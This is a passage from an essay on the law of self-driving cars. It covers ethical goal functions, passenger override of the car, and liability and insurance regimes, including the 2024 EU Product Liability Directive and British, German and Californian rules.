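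Reed and colleagues want to take these decisions away from manufacturers. They propose that legislators set "ethical goal functions", mathematical statements of how much a society values the things at stake on the road, with safety first. The car would then calculate which action scores highest, even if that action breaks a traffic rule. Governments would consult the public, test the function in simulation and revise it in response to incidents. Each country could have its own function, and a car would switch to the local one when it crossed a border.

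This proposal is the most serious attempt to give exceptions the same democratic basis as the rules. Reed and colleagues were too pessimistic in thinking that self-driving cars could not realistically be adopted on public roads without such functions or a complete overhaul of the traffic rules, since Waymo has given millions of rides without either. But we still need to decide who should set the weights. A harder problem is that the proposal may not settle the cases it is meant for. If safety comes first, the car has no reason to cross an empty lane to pass the van unless waiting is dangerous. Otherwise, it would pass only if the legislature also gave some weight to keeping traffic moving, and respondents were divided on that.

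The proposal is also hard to reconcile with another condition of legitimacy. For Leenes and colleagues, a norm built into a machine must be knowable as well as properly made. They expect that robots will not come with a list of what the robots allow, so users will have to find out by trial and error. A goal function is less knowable than a speed limit on a sign, because few voters could read one and foresee what the car will do behind a van. Reed and colleagues even count it as an advantage that regulators do not need to understand utility functions.

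An example from Leenes's inaugural lecture at Tilburg, *Harde lessen* ("Hard lessons", 2010), suggests a partial remedy. The lecture compares two ways of blocking an illegal website. The browser can report that it cannot find the server, which hides the norm, or that somebody has blocked the page because its content is illegal, which reveals it. A self-driving car could likewise tell its passengers that it is waiting because of the solid line, and its maker could publish the circumstances in which the car will cross one. People could then object to the policy, though it would still not be democratic.

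### Should the passenger be able to overrule the car?

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a deeper worry about machines that make disobedience impossible. He argues that in a moral community, people should do the right thing for the right reasons. Leenes and colleagues give the example of a metro turnstile as tall as a person. Nobody can get past it without a valid ticket, so having one is no longer evidence of honesty.

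Brownsword applied the argument to cars in 2005, and Leenes retold the example in his own lecture, four years before his paper with Lucivero. In the example, society accepts a "fully automatic car" because it is safer. People eventually forget the debate about introducing it, and the car is no longer a form of regulation but "just how you are transported from East to West". Brownsword thinks a community that regulates itself entirely through technology has stopped functioning as a moral community. Leenes was not sure he shared this pessimism, but he put the concern on his research agenda. Later in the lecture he called road traffic an ideal field for techno-regulation, because human drivers react too slowly and are too stubborn and antisocial to keep traffic flowing.

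Brownsword's argument is strongest against a speed limiter in an ordinary car, where the driver loses the chance to keep to the limit by choice. It is much weaker for a passenger in a self-driving car, who, like a train passenger, isn't choosing whether to speed. The car's designers now make the moral choice, and they can still do the right thing for the wrong reasons, for instance by making the car keep to the limit only because they fear bad publicity.

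The worry about forgetting still applies when the car does the driving. Leenes and colleagues make a similar point about data protection, arguing that when rules are enforced automatically, people start to forget that they were ever rules. Passengers who have never driven may have little idea why a speed limit is 30 and not 50, and they will be voting on it. The passenger with a bleeding friend on the back seat also still has a moral choice to make, and a car that doesn't respond to them takes it away.

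Leenes and colleagues note that designers decide whether a person can override a robot's actions. They are not impressed by kill switches, because a robot that has been switched off does nothing, and here the car would simply stay stopped behind the stationary van. They describe a better arrangement in the home of an elderly man, where the cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them on, but he could override them. A similar override in a car would put other people at greater risk, because a passenger who sends the car into the oncoming lane endangers whoever is coming the other way, while a man who turns his cooker back on mostly endangers himself.

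That is roughly why Reed and colleagues reject the "Ethical Knob", a 2017 proposal by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor. The knob would let an occupant choose whether the car favours third parties, favours its passengers or treats everyone equally. Reed and colleagues object that a car set to favour its passengers could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. The Law Commission's respondents also would not support letting a car speed merely because its user asked.

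Some of them preferred to have a person take over when the car needs to leave the road, since a person can judge the risks and answer for the decision. The usual objection, that sudden handovers are dangerous, matters little when the car is stopped behind a parked van and there is plenty of time. But many passengers cannot take over at all. Google advertised its car with a blind man in the driver's seat, and Leenes and colleagues count the independence of blind and elderly people among the technology's main benefits. They weigh this against the loss to people who enjoy driving, for whom a car means freedom, comfort and excitement as well as transport. Safety is one of several values at stake, and an override that only able drivers can use would distribute the others unevenly. It would also reduce privacy if the car had to record who gave the order. Leenes observed in 2010 that Dutch motorists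 strongly objected to a road-pricing scheme, partly because they did not know who would see the records of their journeys.

In the van example, the passenger is impatient but usually has no information that the car lacks, because the car can detect the line and the oncoming lane at least as well. The passenger with the wounded friend, however, knows the one fact that makes the exception lawful. There is therefore a much better case for a button that reports an emergency than for one that lets the passenger ignore the rules, although the car would still have to determine how far to trust the report.

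## Who answers when a self-driving car does harm or breaks a rule?

When a human driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver's insurer normally compensates the cyclist and the state fines or prosecutes the driver. If the car was driving itself, it is not obvious who should compensate the cyclist or face the penalty. The prospect of paying gives whoever is liable a reason to try to make the car comply with the law, but as Prakken (2016) notes, they still have to get it to do so.

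The RoboLaw project worked mainly on compensation. Maurice Schellekens, a senior researcher at Leenes's institute in Tilburg, wrote its legal study of cars. Leenes and Lucivero adopted a cautious version of the study's conclusions in their 2017 article. The abstract of *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* does not mention liability.

### How the bill moves to the manufacturer

Schellekens (2015), in *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law*, starts from the European rule of strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and the injured person has to prove the defect. The rule seldom matters while people drive, because a driver's mistake explains most crashes. A passenger in a self-driving car makes no driving mistakes,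 so a bad manoeuvre starts to look like a defect in the car. De Bruyne and Werbrouck, in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, expect the same shift. Schellekens thinks the shift may begin even with cars a person has to supervise, since supervisors get distracted and the manufacturer may have to design for that.

Safer cars can leave their manufacturers paying more for crashes, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100,000 ordinary cars have 1,000 crashes a year, which cost €20,000 each, or €20 million in total. Manufacturers are liable for 5 percent of the crashes and pay €1 million, while drivers and their insurers pay the other €19 million. Self-driving cars then replace all of these cars and crashes fall by half, so the total cost drops to €10 million. But manufacturers are now liable for 80 percent of the crashes, so they pay €8 million, eight times as much as before.

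That alone should not keep the cars off the market. Manufacturers pay €70 more per car per year, while owners and their insurers pay €170 less. A manufacturer could add the €70 to the price and the owner would still save money. It becomes a problem when nobody can predict the cost. If a manufacturer fears that courts might award five times as much, it must plan for €400 per car, which is more than all the crashes cost before. Leenes and colleagues describe the risk as both "too considerable, and too uncertain". They think strict liability may discourage development if it applies before the technology is mature.

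Schellekens traces much of the uncertainty to the question of how safe people may expect a self-driving car to be. One possible standard is that the cars cause fewer and less severe accidents than human drivers. A much higher standard is that a car be at least as good as the best human driver, crashing only where that driver would have crashed. Society gains as soon as the cars meet the first, statistical standard, but only large-scale use can prove that they do. A court judges a single crash, and may find it easier to ask whether a good driver would have avoided it. Because self-driving cars fail in different ways from people, a court could still rule against a car that hit an obstacle any sober person would have seen, even if its fleet prevents many drunk-driving deaths.

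Manufacturers therefore have a reason to wait until their cars meet the higher standard. Schellekens calls this delay the chilling effect of liability law. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by attaching warnings to the car. In a 2004 case about an airport, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a warning is adequate only if people can be expected to act on it. Schellekens attributes the delay to fear of bad publicity as well as liability, and reforming liability law would not prevent press coverage of crashes.

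### Insurance instead of an exemption

Schellekens wants to keep the incentive that liability gives manufacturers to prevent crashes, which an exemption would remove. He cites a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent. In an invented example, a software fix costs €1 million and prevents 100 crashes that would have cost €2 million in total. A manufacturer that has to pay for those crashes will make the fix, whereas an exempt manufacturer would save no money by making it, though it might protect its reputation.

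Schellekens would instead have an insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was substandard. He expects insurers to use this power sparingly, because they benefit from cars that crash less and have little interest in pursuing a conscientious manufacturer over bad luck. If they pursue manufacturers over only 100 of the 500 crashes in the example, the manufacturers' bill falls from €8 million to €2 million.

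This is the weakest step in the argument. An insurer that can recover €20,000 has a reason to do so however safe the fleet is, while the benefit of sparing a good manufacturer is shared among all insurers. If insurers pursue every case they can win, the bill is still €8 million, but with insurers as the claimants. Schellekens concedes that some insurers will be opportunistic, and that in an uncompetitive market they may not mind accidents much, since they can raise premiums. He offers the scheme as a way to contain the problem. Disputes with the manufacturer should also be less emotional, because the other party would be a company instead of an injured person.

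Several European countries already have liability rules that could suit self-driving cars. In Germany, the keeper of a car, roughly the person who holds it in their name, is liable when its operation injures somebody, even without fault, and must insure against this. Nobody has to establish whether a person or the software was driving. The rules differ between countries, and the Dutch version protects pedestrians and cyclists but does not cover a collision between two cars. Liability insurance also does not help a keeper who is alone in the car when it hits a tree.

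Sweden covers traffic injuries with first-party insurance, which pays for the insured side's own injuries, whoever was at fault. People in a car claim on that car's policy, and a pedestrian claims on the policy of the car that hit them. This saves legal costs and compensates more people. It also gives drivers less reason to be careful, but that matters less when the car drives itself.

The main drawback is the price, because claims are easier to make and other countries have less generous social insurance than Sweden to absorb part of the cost. If a country required this insurance only for self-driving cars, they might cost more to insure than ordinary cars, which would be hard to justify if they are safer. Schellekens still thinks the model deserves serious consideration. The project's *Final Report Summary*, on the European Commission's research website CORDIS, repeats that recommendation.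 In their discussion of liability, Leenes and colleagues say more vaguely that insurance may make up for the shortcomings of the rules on driverless vehicles, possibly after further analysis, and they do not mention Sweden.

### Does liability really deter manufacturers?

Leenes and colleagues take their main evidence for a chilling effect from American aviation. They report that litigation had almost wiped out the industry before Congress limited manufacturers' liability in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. They call the industry commercial aviation, but the act concerns small aircraft outside scheduled passenger service. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok later found that accidents became less frequent after the change because aircraft users invested more in safety.

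Leenes and colleagues infer that manufacturers did not cut their own spending on safety, but greater care by pilots and owners could have hidden the effects of a cut. The act also mostly barred claims over aircraft at least 18 years old, so manufacturers remained liable for new ones. Above all, a pilot can respond to weaker legal protection by flying more carefully, while a passenger in a self-driving car can do almost nothing to reduce the risk. The aviation case is some evidence that lawsuits can shrink an industry, but little evidence on whether an exemption for self-driving cars would be safe.

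The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that product liability improves safety much. Leenes and colleagues cite their finding that nobody has measured any effect of American product liability rules on product safety. A company may already be careful in order to protect its reputation. In theory, strict liability also gives a company no more reason to be careful than ordinary negligence liability does, because it only adds the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Schellekens replies that market forces suffice only where safety regulation is strong. In 2015 the authorities were struggling to specify what a self-driving car must be able to do, so society depended more on liability.

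In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Other carmakers followed, and a representative of a major manufacturer had already said something similar at a RoboLaw meeting in 2013. These promises suggest that liability was not deterring the largest companies, but Volvo risked little by making one, because it was not yet selling a car that could drive itself without supervision and European law would have made it pay for defects anyway. Waymo's robotaxis are better evidence, because the company runs them on a large scale without a general exemption from American product liability law. Liability clearly did not stop the technology, but it may have delayed it or kept out companies with less money than Waymo's parent.

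There is a good case for keeping manufacturers strictly liable. They write the software, collect data from the whole fleet and can correct an error in every car at once. If the law required proof of negligence, an injured cyclist would have to show what a reasonable engineer would have done differently, using evidence that the manufacturer holds. CORDIS notes that substantial liability may improve safety and make people more willing to accept robots, though it may slow development. Leenes and colleagues worry that strict rules will help foreign competitors, who develop the product elsewhere and sell it back later. That is a better argument against banning tests than against product liability, because product liability also applies to imported cars.

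### The law in December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 rules for products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to include that day. Cars put on the market before then stay under the old rules.

The directive makes manufacturers of self-driving cars more exposed in several ways:

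- Software now counts as a product in its own right, so the company that supplied the driving software can be liable alongside the carmaker.
- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can no longer do so if the defect lies in software under its control, or in its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
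- The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the car did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

The presumption about safety requirements could link compensation to traffic law. If a court treats obeying traffic rules as a mandatory requirement for the car's approval, a victim who proves that the car ran a red light would not also have to prove a defect.

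Overall, the directive increases manufacturers' liability, which is the opposite of what someone worried about a chilling effect would want. Countries cannot adopt more lenient rules, which seems to rule out the liability exemption that Leenes and colleagues suggested for makers of robotic prostheses. The directive also keeps the phrase about the safety a person is entitled to expect, so Schellekens's question about which human driver to compare the car with remains open. Manufacturers can still use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

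The directive is easier to reconcile with his proposal on insurance. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim against the manufacturer, and national rules that don't depend on a defect, such as keeper's liability in Germany, remain in place. A country could still add Swedish-style insurance.

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from that day, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until a country turns the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a private company.

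The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member who favours them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The withdrawal matters less for cars than for most AI because strict liability already covers many traffic injuries.

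Britain has come closest to RoboLaw's advice. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, contrast Germany's focus on the keeper and driver with the focus on insurance in Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under that act, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer also compensates the insured person, which closes the gap that Schellekens found in keeper liability.

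Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is above the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk, but below the best. The car must also drive legally, which the act defines as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", rather than no risk at all. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, and the regulator can penalise the company behind the system instead. Most of this is not yet in operation. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

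Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving left the keeper's liability and compulsory insurance in place, much as Schellekens had suggested. It allows cars without a driver in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" is available remotely. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, as when it is stuck behind a parked delivery van, it must put itself in a safe state and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve.

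California's new rule deals with traffic violations rather than compensation, so it neither follows nor departs from RoboLaw's advice on compensation. Police there used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, they can send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The law set no fine for this, but a standard traffic fine would hardly trouble a large company. The state's motor vehicle department can impose a stronger sanction by restricting or suspending the permit that the whole fleet needs.
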